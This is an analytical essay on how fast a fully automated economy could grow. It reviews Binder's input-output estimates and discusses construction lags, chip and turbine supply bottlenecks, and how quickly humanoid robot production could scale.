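Other rich countries give similar results. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them, using coarser data with 45 sectors per country. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies book profits earned elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital figures look faulty. The remaining rates range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. He found no reliable data for China, but he wrote in the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion* that he would expect somewhat faster growth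 there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

### Changing the methods but not the technology

American firms chose their 2017 methods when workers were expensive and loans were cheap. In a fully automated economy, labour would be cheap and capital would be valuable because it could reproduce itself within a year. In Part 3 of the series, Binder therefore lets firms switch methods, but only to ones that already exist or that industry once used. He assumes emergency utilization, central cost estimates for robots and computing, and the shortest construction delays anyone has demonstrated. The resulting starting rate is 0.68 per year.

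Binder is most confident about removing what firms buy only for their human staff. Automated factories need no offices, payroll departments, canteens or locker rooms, and their trucks need no cabs. He goes through the table product by product, cutting most such items completely and trimming vehicles and process buildings by 10%. This raises the growth rate to 0.88 per year. He has to guess at some items, such as how much legal and accounting work exists to manage employees, but few people would dispute the general point.

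Old production methods have the next-best support, because industry has already used them successfully. Over seven decades, American industry raised output per worker mainly by giving each worker more equipment. That also raised the capital needed per unit of output, so the free-labour growth rate was more than twice as high in 1947 as in 2017. A robot economy would do better with a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty workers but uses little capital than with a modern mill that has five workers and far more machinery.

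Binder treats the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as islands that can trade some goods, and has a computer choose the cheapest source for each. An island must make its goods entirely by the methods of its time, so a 1972 aluminium smelter has to be built with 1972 construction methods. Only 97 of the 398 sectors make products similar enough to compare. Binder can match physical quantities for the most comparable products, such as electricity, but for others he has to rely on inflation-adjusted sales figures, which are weaker evidence that two products are the same.

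Better management has a smaller effect. Plants at the 90th percentile of their industry get about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that AI managers could close about a third of that gap. He also assumes that half of the improvement comes from saving labour, which matters little when robots are cheap.

Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment could matter more. Suppose one machine lasts 30 years, and a flimsier one does the same job for half the price but lasts only eight. At 5% interest, the sturdy machine's yearly interest and wear come to about 8.3% of its price, and the flimsy one's come to 8.8% of that same price, so the sturdy one is slightly better. If capital could instead earn 80% a year, the sturdy machine would cost 83% and the flimsy one 46%. The logic is sound, but the size of the gain depends on how far engineers could slim down each type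 of equipment. Binder's limits for this are estimates by the AI model Claude, not measurements. Slimming equipment down to those limits, with no other changes, raises growth from 0.68 to just under 0.85.

Shifting each industry towards more labour and less machinery has the weakest support. Economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, and Binder extrapolates from those measurements to a fall of about 92% in the cost of labour. He says the results should not be taken too seriously. This change also overlaps with the old production methods, which used more labour because it was cheaper, so he never combines the two.

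| Changes to 2017 methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 12 months |
| No offices or services for human staff | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, plus old methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 months |
| No human overhead, better management, shorter-lived capital, more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6½ months |
| No human overhead, better management, shorter-lived capital, old methods for all comparable goods | 1.69–1.84 | 4½–5 months |

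Binder's central estimate is that a fully automated economy could grow at a rate of 1 to 2 per year, doubling every four to eight months. The two best-supported changes are enough to reach the lower end, but reaching the upper end requires nearly all the changes to work about as well as he assumes.

### Earlier and rougher estimates

Davidson and Hadshar also estimated the initial doubling time in two simpler ways. In one, they compared the value of factories' annual output with the value of their capital. Binder's data allow a similar check. In 2017 the United States produced about $19.6 trillion of final goods and services with the $34 trillion of capital in his data, a ratio of 0.58 per year. Subtracting several percentage points for wear leaves roughly 0.5, not far from the 0.61 he gets from 398 sectors.

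They also estimate how soon a robot would earn back its cost. Binder's $30,000 robot would do so in about six weeks if it replaced labour worth $30 an hour around the clock. Such a short payback time would make investors eager to buy the first robots, but it is a poor measure of how fast the economy could double. A robot earns that wage only while it has machines to run and materials to work on, and those take much longer to reproduce.

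Davidson and Hadshar give the initial doubling time as "a year or less" in one place and "a few years" in another. These correspond to growth rates of at least 0.69 per year and, if "a few" means three, about 0.23 per year. Binder's results favour the shorter time if the economy reinvests all its output. If people consume half of it, he puts the doubling time at 20 months.

Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, reached a similar figure much earlier. He used a standard growth model in which machines become able to substitute for people. His growth rate after that point is

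g = (a + γp) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

where a is the yearly improvement in general technology, p is the rate at which computers get cheaper, β is the weight of ordinary capital in production, and γ is the combined weight of computers and labour. Hanson sets a to 0.01, β to 0.5 and γ to 0.27, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 0.35. Growth comes to 0.45 per year, a doubling time of 18 months, up from 4.3% a year before the change. Raising the weights by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. Reserving some jobs for humans lengthens it to 27 months.

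Binder cites Hanson's result as being in line with his own, but growth has different causes in the two models. Binder assumes that doubling every input doubles output. Hanson assumes diminishing returns, with output rising only about 1.7-fold when capital, computers and labour all double. Copying machines therefore can't sustain growth in his model, and nearly all the extra growth comes from falling computer prices. If those prices stopped falling, his formula would give growth of 4.3% a year, about the same as before machine intelligence. With all technology frozen, as in Binder's Part 1, it would give zero. The similar doubling times are mostly a coincidence, so Hanson's paper is weak support for the idea that self-copying alone would produce rapid growth.

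Engineers have also studied self-copying on a much smaller scale. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the results of a 1980 NASA summer study in which one team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon to build copies of itself from local materials. The team's design target was one copy a year. If every copy also copied itself once a year, 100 tons would become about 100,000 tons in ten years.

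The team's main technical worry was whether the factory could supply itself with every material, part and assembly technique it needs, which it called closure. Von Neumann, who also founded the theory of self-reproducing machines, had avoided this problem in his simplest design by surrounding the machine with ready-made parts. A lunar factory would have to make each part itself, and a single missing component would stop it from copying itself. The NASA team found no contradiction in the idea of a self-copying machine and proposed a method for finding and closing the gaps, but its one-year figure was a specification for a factory that nobody has built. A national economy is a better starting point in this respect, because it already makes most of what its industries use.

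### How far to trust the calculation

The best evidence for input-output analysis comes from Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed it in the 1930s. In 1945 he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. Raising machinery's share of output 16-fold is a far larger change than that five-year projection for a familiar kind of economy had to cover, and no one has tested whether the proportions in the tables would hold through it.

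Measuring steel or electricity in dollars instead of physical units doesn't change the growth rate if every buyer pays the same price for a given product, because it only rescales that product's entries in the tables. Errors arise when a sector combines products with different prices and mixes of inputs. Merging the 398 US sectors into 45 lowers the free-labour rate from 0.61 to 0.54, so broad categories seem to make the overall estimate too low. But they can also hide a scarce product among abundant ones.

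Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy. In effect, he assumes that American industry could make the goods it now imports, using the average methods of the matching American sector. This is a weakness in estimating how fast the United States could grow alone. It matters less for the world as a whole, which has no imports, and the similar rates in other rich countries suggest that American methods are not unusual.

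The calculation assumes full automation, but Binder argues that a few exceptions would not matter much at first. If humans still had to do one task in 20, the people freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. This holds only if the displaced workers can do the remaining task, which is doubtful if it takes years of training. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That objection is fair and consistent with Binder's description of his result as a maximum rate.

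### The dispute over chips

In the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that they had expected cutting-edge chips to be the main bottleneck, because doubling their production every year with current technology might be very hard. Binder replied that he was calculating how fast an economy could grow once it had the right mix of industries, not how fast today's economy could change. There, he wrote, chips make up a small part of the capital even at pessimistic prices, and a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. He conceded that a chip bottleneck might not show up in the tables because chips are grouped into a broader sector, and said he had not looked into it in detail.

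The reader was not persuaded, because chip-making is very complex and slow to expand, and money may not speed it up enough. The shortage might come at the economy's fourth doubling rather than its first. Another commenter suggested distinguishing the most advanced chips, which require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print their finest patterns, from chips with larger features, which would be much easier to mass-produce.

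Binder makes a strong case that even a large rise in chip prices would be affordable, since data centres take up 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing economy and chips are about half of a data centre's capital. But even a cheap component can delay everything that depends on it if its makers can't expand quickly, and Binder's data are poorly suited to detecting such a bottleneck. The capital accounts cover only about 70 broad industries, so his model gives a chip plant the same capital per dollar of output as the electronics industry in general, although chip plants are exceptionally expensive. The model also assumes a closed economy, so it replaces the most advanced lithography machines, which come from the Dutch company ASML, with the output of American machine builders.

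Part 3 addresses some of this by giving each industry its own construction and start-up delays, with extra time for chip plants. This hardly changes the overall growth rate. A more direct test would be to give advanced chips and their lithography machines separate capital requirements, which Binder has not done. If those machines proved slow to multiply, an automated economy could use older types of chip, but it would need more chips and more electricity for the same amount of computation. Its growth rate would then move towards the ten-times-cost column.

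## Construction times and equipment supply

The construction lag is the time between committing materials to a new plant and the plant starting production. During that time, the materials add nothing to growth. The lag has a modest effect on today's economy, which grows by a few percent while a factory is built, but a much larger effect on an economy that doubles every year.

### How delay limits compounding

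Suppose there is only one kind of capital, it never wears out, and each unit of it makes k units of new capital a year. If new capital went to work at once, the economy would grow at rate k. If it takes T years to become useful, the capital that starts work today comes from output the economy made T years ago, when it was smaller:

dK/dt = k × K(t − T)

Here K is the stock of capital. If K grows as exp(gt), then T years ago it was exp(−gT) times its present size, which gives

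g = k exp(−gT)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a given delay slows growth more when the economy is growing faster. With a lag of half a year and k = 2, g is about 1.13. Half a year earlier the economy was about 57% of its present size, and 57% of 2 is about 1.13. The table gives the growth rate per year for other cases.

| Lag | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
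| None | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 months | 0.82 | 1.41 | 2.27 |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 1.13 | 1.71 |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Without a lag, doubling k from 2 to 4 doubles the growth rate. With a six-month lag, it raises the growth rate by only about half, from 1.13 to 1.71. Once the lag is long compared with the doubling time, growth depends mostly on the lag and rises only with the logarithm of k. Cheaper machines and leaner production methods therefore bring diminishing gains unless builders also get faster. For an economy with k = 4, cutting the lag from six months to three raises growth to 2.27. To grow that fast with a six-month lag, it would need a k of about 7.

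### The effect on Binder's growth rates

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same idea to all 398 American sectors. Today's prices already include the interest investors pay while a factory is being built. At 5% interest, a two-year lag adds about 10% to the cost of capital. Binder adds the growth that an economy forgoes beyond this interest, using one lag for structures and another for equipment. The rates below assume emergency utilization and his central costs for robots and computing.

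| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

A six-month delay in building structures lengthens the doubling time from about 10½ months to 12, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 17. Slow equipment deliveries reduce growth as much as slow building does, because equipment and structures have about equal weight in the fastest-growing economy. With k = 0.79 and a six-month delay on everything, the simple equation predicts growth of 0.59 per year, close to the 0.58 Binder gets from the detailed model.

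These lags are shorter than the construction times behind them. Builders commit materials gradually, so in a six-month project the foundations wait six months to become useful and the last machines hardly wait at all. The average wait is about three months. Half the construction time is a good approximation for projects of up to about a year, but it understates the cost of longer ones, because the materials committed first miss several doublings. If builders spend evenly over a construction time of L years, the exact cost multiple is

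(exp(gL) − 1) ÷ gL

By this formula, Binder's six-month lag corresponds to a construction time of just under a year, and his two-year lag to about three and a half years. Even if every structure in the economy took that long and equipment arrived six months late, output would still double every 18 months. Binder expects robot crews working around the clock to finish structures in three to six months, which would put the economy near the left of the table.

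Construction and delivery delays reduce growth more in faster-growing economies. After an allowance for costlier mining and energy, delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures cut Binder's growth rate from 0.70 to 0.59 at emergency utilization, a loss of 16%. If plants ran every hour of the week, the same delays would cut it from 1.20 to 0.95, a loss of 21%.

### How long real projects take

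The last column below applies the formula to an economy that doubles every year. A multiple of 2.5 means that if the materials in a project had gone into the average investment instead, they could have grown 2.5-fold by the time the project was completed. The time for the Tesla factory comes from Denain and Rivière, and the others are rounded from dates that the owners or builders announced.

| Project | Construction time | Cost multiple |
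|---|---|---|
| Tesla car factory, Shanghai, to trial production | 8 months | 1.3 |
| Kamuthi solar farm, India (648 MW) | 8 months | 1.3 |
| Three gas power stations, Egypt (14.4 GW in total) | 27½ months | 2.5 |
| TSMC chip plant, Kumamoto, Japan, to volume production | 32 months | 2.9 |
| Changji–Guquan high-voltage line, China (3,300 km) | 3 years | 3.4 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 reactor, Japan, to grid connection | 39 months | 3.8 |
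| TSMC's first chip plant in Arizona, to volume production | 3½ years | 4.3 |
| Vogtle 3 reactor, United States, to commercial operation | 10 years 4 months | about 180 |

Several of these projects were among the fastest of their kind, so the table shows what builders can do when they hurry rather than typical construction times. Tesla's contractors finished the Shanghai building in 168 days, and fitting out the production line accounts for most of the remaining time. Denain and Rivière estimate that a Chinese factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, or six to nine if cost is not a constraint, and that an equivalent Western factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing plant avoids much of that wait. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles.

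Similar factories take two or three times as long to build in the West as in China, and one large reactor took 39 months to build while another took more than ten years. Physical limits, such as how fast concrete sets, are much the same everywhere, so most of the difference must come from working hours, experience, supply chains and regulation. A country determined to build quickly could change all of these.

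The cost multiples also change which technologies are worth building. If a reactor and a solar farm cost the same per unit of electricity today, the reactor would cost about three times as much in an economy that doubled every year, even if builders matched the Japanese record. A solar farm can also start producing power as each block of panels is finished, while a reactor produces nothing until it is complete.

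### Steps that can't be hurried

Some steps have physical minimum times. Concrete gains strength as it reacts with water, and precast parts cure for about two weeks. The heat-resistant lining of a new furnace must dry and warm up slowly, or steam will crack it. Catalysts need conditioning before a chemical plant can run at full rate, and crops and cell cultures need time to grow.

Most of these minimums are days or weeks, far less than the time it takes to build a plant today. Binder's starting rate for 2017 methods is 0.68 per year, which accounts for these minimums but not for permits. This happens to match his result for a uniform six-month structure lag.

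Chip production is harder to speed up than most manufacturing. An advanced wafer spends about 90 days in production, and a new plant needs many rounds of production to find and remove the causes of defects. Binder assumes AI could cut the 90 days to 30. That may be possible, since wafers spend much of their time waiting for the next machine, but keeping the wait short requires costly spare machines. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by someone who works on chip yields, predicts that AGI will do the engineering work 100 to 1,000 times faster. Engineering work would then no longer delay a new plant, but each trial of a new setting would still have to pass through the machines.

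Delays also grow with the size of an order. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* shows this for AI developers. A company that spends less than $30 million on computing can rent existing chips almost immediately. Companies with larger budgets have to buy chips, and those with the largest need new data centres and chip plants, which take several years to build. Tesla could equip one factory in Shanghai from existing suppliers. If thousands of companies tried to do the same in one year, they would first need more suppliers.

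### Waiting in line for turbines

Demand for gas turbines has outgrown supply. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) reports delivery times of five years and yearly demand above 100 GW, three times the pre-pandemic level. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi dominate the market for large turbines.

| Maker | Orders and reservations, mid-2026 | Output or capacity per year | Announced expansion |
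|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | 20 GW | 30 GW by 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15–16 GW | 15 more large-turbine units in 2027, on top of 35 |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW (large turbines) | – | double the 2024 level |

The GE Vernova and Mitsubishi expansion plans come from Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026), and the Siemens Energy figures come from Utility Dive's *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026). The Mitsubishi backlog is from Penrod's *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (2026). In a single quarter, GE Vernova signed orders and reservations for 20 GW and shipped 3 GW. By November it expected to end the year with at least 130 GW under contract, according to *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), from the Russian technology site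 ServerNews.

Most of a five-year wait for a gas turbine passes before the manufacturer starts building it. When the queue is short, the work can go quickly. Egypt ordered three huge power stations from Siemens in June 2015, and all 24 of their large gas turbines were running by July 2018. Making the turbines and building the stations took three years, about as long as many buyers now wait for a turbine alone.

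Fabrication time belongs in T, but queue time does not, because a turbine under construction ties up steel, machines and factory space, while an order waiting in the queue ties up nothing. A long queue is a sign that manufacturing capacity is too small, and it shrinks when makers expand. At 20 GW a year, GE Vernova would need almost six years to work through 116 GW. If it shipped 20 GW in the first year and doubled its output each year after that, it would finish in under three.

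Binder leaves equipment queues out of his calculation because an economy growing steadily in the right proportions would have none. That is right for the steady state, but queues would be widespread during the changeover, and how long they lasted would depend on how quickly suppliers could build new plants.

### Transformers, electrical steel and skilled workers

Every large power station needs transformers, which raise the voltage so that electricity can travel long distances with little loss. *The Physical Cliff* (Saville, 2026) put American lead times in March at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect generators to the grid. Since 2019, demand for power transformers had risen 119% and their prices 77%. Switchgear, the equipment that connects and disconnects circuits, had a lead time of more than 44 weeks.

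Saville runs a company that sells manufacturing software, so he has a commercial interest in the shortage he describes. He also treats lead times as physical limits, but Binder says a large transformer takes about three months to make. If so, roughly nine-tenths of a 128-week lead time is spent waiting for production to start. Manufacturers are adding capacity, and Saville counts about $1.8 billion of announced expansions in North America since 2023. Siemens Energy planned to open a plant in North Carolina in early 2027, Eaton one in South Carolina later that year, and Hitachi Energy one in Virginia in 2028. According to Utility Dive, Siemens Energy also intends to raise its overall transformer and switchgear capacity by about 50% by 2030.

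Electrical steel is a more serious constraint. Transformer cores use a grade whose crystals all point the same way, which reduces energy losses. The world makes about 2.5 million tonnes of it a year, and the United States has one producer, Cleveland-Cliffs. Saville writes that new capacity takes three to five years, citing the Chinese steelmaker Beijing Shougang, which started a line in 2023 and was still bringing it up to full output in 2026. That line's 90,000 tonnes a year would add less than 4% to world supply. Large transformers still depend on this steel, but many small ones already have cores of amorphous metal, so Saville's claim that nothing can replace it is too strong.

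As with chips, a larger industry could make up for the long lead times if companies planned ahead. If the economy doubles every year and a steel line takes four years to build, the lines that companies start today must suit an economy 16 times as large. But nobody is building for a 16-fold increase now, so the shortage would limit an unexpected boom for its first few years.

Skilled workers are also scarce. Saville cites an American Welding Society projection that the United States will be short 427,000 welders by 2028, and adds that the country lacks 64,000 tool and die makers. Such projections normally count replacements for retirees, so they overstate how many jobs would stay empty. Still, training a welder to aerospace standards takes about four years, and workers wind large transformers by hand over several weeks. Saville quotes the trade publication Fastmarkets as saying that no one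 can automate the winding. If that stayed true, the economy could not be automated as fully as Binder's calculation requires. If robots learned these skills, each new robot could have them at once, and the four years of training would no longer matter.

### Would suppliers expand fast enough?

Suppliers may refuse to build factories for demand they don't expect to last. Turbine makers have good reason to worry, because they had too much capacity for most of the past decade, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Siemens Energy Posts Record Backlog* (2026). A turbine factory that opens just as orders collapse could lose money for years.

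The manufacturers sound cautious about expanding but willing to change their plans. In late 2025, Utility Dive reported that GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no justification yet for going beyond 20 GW a year. By the following summer, the company was planning for 30 GW. Jaffe quotes an analyst who thinks it will carry out the plan only if enough orders become firm, and Strazik said he needed more time to judge demand for 2032. Mitsubishi's finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, said that doubling capacity did not mean the company would immediately try to book twice as many orders.

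Siemens Energy's executives have been more confident. In Bloomberg's *Siemens Energy Sees Data Centers Driving Demand Into 2030s* (2026), finance chief Maria Ferraro described the growth in demand as structural and said major parts of the business were sold out until 2030 and beyond. Another executive told S&P Global that supply, not demand, was limiting the market despite the industry's expansion. In November the company's executives said strong turbine demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). But Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* already described a slowdown in new orders at GE Vernova, and such news makes manufacturers hesitate.

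So the objection is partly right. Suppliers do expand when orders pile up, but cautiously. Going from 20 to 30 GW in about four years means growing 10% a year, which would double output in seven years. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Makers with few rivals can profit from scarcity without adding much capacity, although high prices also attract competitors. Saville wrote in March that no one else was entering the market, but by September the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia was returning to the United States, according to *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026).

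This caution is a response to financial risk, which buyers can take over by guaranteeing purchases for years ahead or paying for the factory themselves, as governments have done in wartime. High returns would also reduce the risk. If capital earned 80% a year, as it might in an economy growing at Binder's rates, a new turbine factory would recover its cost in about 15 months of full orders, so it would not need decades of demand.

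Suppliers' own suppliers also cause delays. A turbine maker needs large forgings, and the forge needs nickel alloys from a third company. If each company waits for firm orders from its customer before it expands, and each expansion takes two years, the third company finishes after six years. If all three start together, they finish after two. Buyers who wanted maximum speed would therefore have to finance the whole chain at once and know in advance which parts would run short.

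## The first years: from today's economy to an automated one

If AGI arrived tomorrow, few of the factories and robots in Binder's calculation would exist. People would still do nearly all the physical work, so the first gains in output would have to come from making them more productive.

### AI directing human workers

Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold estimate for AI-directed labour multiplies factors of two for workers, three for firms and two for office workers who take manual jobs. The product is 12, which they round down to about ten.

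The estimate for individual workers is based on studies of how much output varies among people in the same job. In one set of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced about 1.2 times the average. If performance follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, who outperforms all but about one in 700 colleagues, produces 1.6 times the average. A similar study gives 1.9. For firms, Forethought's note cites three papers in which a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations for firms, rather than three, because AI could improve a firm's planning much sooner than its equipment. They give no data on how many office workers would switch.

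In a comment under the note, a reader relays David Manheim's doubt that worker quality follows a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, AI that brought everyone up to their level would raise output by much more than a factor of two. That may be true of some jobs, but machines set the pace of much factory work, and nobody has shown that an average welder guided by AI can match the best one.

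The bigger problem is that the factors overlap. A firm with excellent workers also counts as an excellent firm in the statistics, so multiplying the two gains double-counts part of the improvement. Binder is also far more cautious about management, and his assumptions imply a gain of about 17% rather than a threefold one.

Limited machines and materials would also hold back output. Twice as many manual workers, each twice as productive, would supply four times as much labour. In the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard growth formula, output is proportional to labour raised to the power of labour's share of income, which is about 0.6 in rich countries. Four times the labour with the same equipment would therefore produce 4^0.6, or 2.3, times the output. Including Binder's gain from better management would raise this to 2.7 times, while Davidson and Hadshar's would raise it to almost seven.

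Even 2.7 may be too high for the first year or two, because steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night. Binder's growth rates imply that American industry could produce about a third more than now at emergency utilization, and a little over twice as much if every machine ran every hour of the week. Output could go beyond that only if AI got more out of each machine-hour or firms installed more machines. AI-directed labour could plausibly double output within a few years, but a tenfold increase would need several times as much equipment. The extra workers could still staff night shifts and bring factories close to emergency utilization before there were enough robots to do it.

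Binder also expects human workers to be in demand at first. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, so prices of physical goods would rise. Idle factories would restart, and more people might work in factories than before while the boom lasted.

### How many robots could factories make?

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months from a tiny base. Most buyers wanted the humanoids for research or publicity.

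Denain and Rivière then worked out which parts would run short first. Existing suppliers make enough cameras, bearings and batteries for far more robots. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a limb. A typical humanoid in their study uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to around 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any.

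Reducers are easier to scale up than chips because they don't need clean rooms and their tolerances are measured in micrometres instead of nanometres. Current expansion plans would roughly quadruple output by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. More elaborate hands would reduce the number of humanoids. By their count, Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers copied it, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers.

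Finding people to build and run the factories would be easier. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The floor space figure is probably too low, because it is based on the American robot maker Agility's plant reaching 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. The plant currently makes between 150 and 500.

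In Denain and Rivière's main scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027. Companies spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by then and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck, especially with reducers. Their method assumes human managers and builders, so it would underestimate production once large numbers of capable robots were at work.

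Production has grown quickly since their study. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* also counted 16,000 humanoid robots for that year. The company found that makers shipped over 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, makers will ship about 54,000 this year, which implies a doubling time of seven months. Denain and Rivière's scenario starts from about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, which the industry would reach from its third-quarter pace by doubling every ten months.

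Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments that assume ordinary demand are much lower than the surge scenario. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a projection of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. The research company Omdia expects more than a million a year by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). TechNode also reports that industrial and commercial customers took over 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, compared with about 50% a year earlier. That suggests robots are becoming more useful, but "commercial" is a broad term that may include entertainment. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), for instance, uses a robot performing a tea ceremony at a theme park to illustrate the industry's success.

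### A simple model of the first doubling

Robots are only a small part of what an automated economy needs. It also needs its own steelworks, machine shops and power stations, and Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long these would take to build. Binder starts with a simple model in which investors put a fixed share of GDP into a new, fully automated sector. The sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at the von Neumann rate, while the rest of the economy stays the same size. If K is the automated sector's capital, Y is today's GDP, s is the share of GDP that investors put in each year and g is the sector's growth rate, then

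dK/dt = gK + sY

The sector starts with no capital, so after t years it has

K(t) = (sY ÷ g) × (exp(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the whole economy does today. If producing a dollar of yearly output takes r dollars of capital, the sector needs capital worth rY. Setting K(t) equal to rY and solving for t gives

t = ln(1 + gr/s) ÷ g

Binder uses 13% of GDP as a rough upper bound on s, because the United States now invests that share in structures, equipment and housing. The rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services that robot factories couldn't use. The table shows how many years output takes to double when r is 3, which is about the ratio for the US economy today.

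| Share of GDP invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

The middle column matches Binder's results of about five years with investment at 13% of GDP and about twelve years at 0.1%. Cutting investment 130-fold makes the wait for the doubling less than three times as long, because the automated sector soon produces far more capital for itself than outsiders supply. Halving the investment lengthens the wait by roughly the time the automated sector takes to double, which is 14 months when g is 0.6.

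Investors have already shown they can move sums of this size. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and should spend about twice that in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 2.4% of American GDP. Investing that share in an automated sector growing at 0.6 per year would double output in about seven years.

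The model uses an r of 3, which describes an economy full of houses and shops. This is inconsistent with a sector that grows at 0.6 per year by reinvesting everything it makes. Such a sector must produce at least 60 cents a year per dollar of capital, so its r can be at most 1.7. With r at 1.7, the first doubling at 13% of GDP takes 3.6 years instead of 4.5. But the model also overstates growth by putting all 13% into robot factories. Nobody would then replace worn-out houses and machines elsewhere, and the old economy would shrink.

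### Which industries would grow first

In the simple model, investors can also turn any kind of output into any kind of capital. In reality, services can't be turned into factory equipment, and the industries that make machinery and metal are small. Binder therefore built a second model with 71 industries. He based it on a coarser version of the American data he used for the von Neumann rate, because solving it for all 398 industries would have taken too long.

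In this model, an imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. The planner can leave a plant idle if its product isn't worth the inputs, but no industry can produce more than its equipment allows. New capacity can use only the materials left over after current production, replacements and household consumption. Binder holds consumption at today's level so that living standards don't fall, and he keeps net exports and technology fixed. The planner aims to end up with the largest possible economy in the proportions that grow fastest.

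Binder argues that a different goal would hardly change the path. A planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in ten years would still build machine shops and steelworks first and switch to shoe factories near the end, as the turnpike theorem predicts.

Machinery and primary metals double within months, construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities take the longest. Utilities include gas and water but are mostly electricity, and Binder considers them the best single guide to the size of the economy because every industry needs energy. The table shows how many years utilities take to grow if new capacity starts operating immediately.

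| Utilities output | Free labour, current use | Central labour costs, current use | Central labour costs, emergency utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Electricity supply grows slowly partly because the industry is already large. Machinery makes up only about 1% of American output, so the planner can double it by diverting a small share of other industries' output. Doubling the power supply means building as many power stations and lines as the country has built over decades, and producing each dollar of electricity takes a lot of capital. The planner also has good reason to delay expanding the power supply. At first, a tonne of steel probably adds more to growth in a machine shop than in a power station, because the shop can make equipment for later power stations.

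At emergency utilization, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second takes 1.4 and the third takes 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached its maximum growth rate, at which it would double every year. Most of the initial delay therefore comes from starting with the wrong mix of industries, which the economy has to correct only once.

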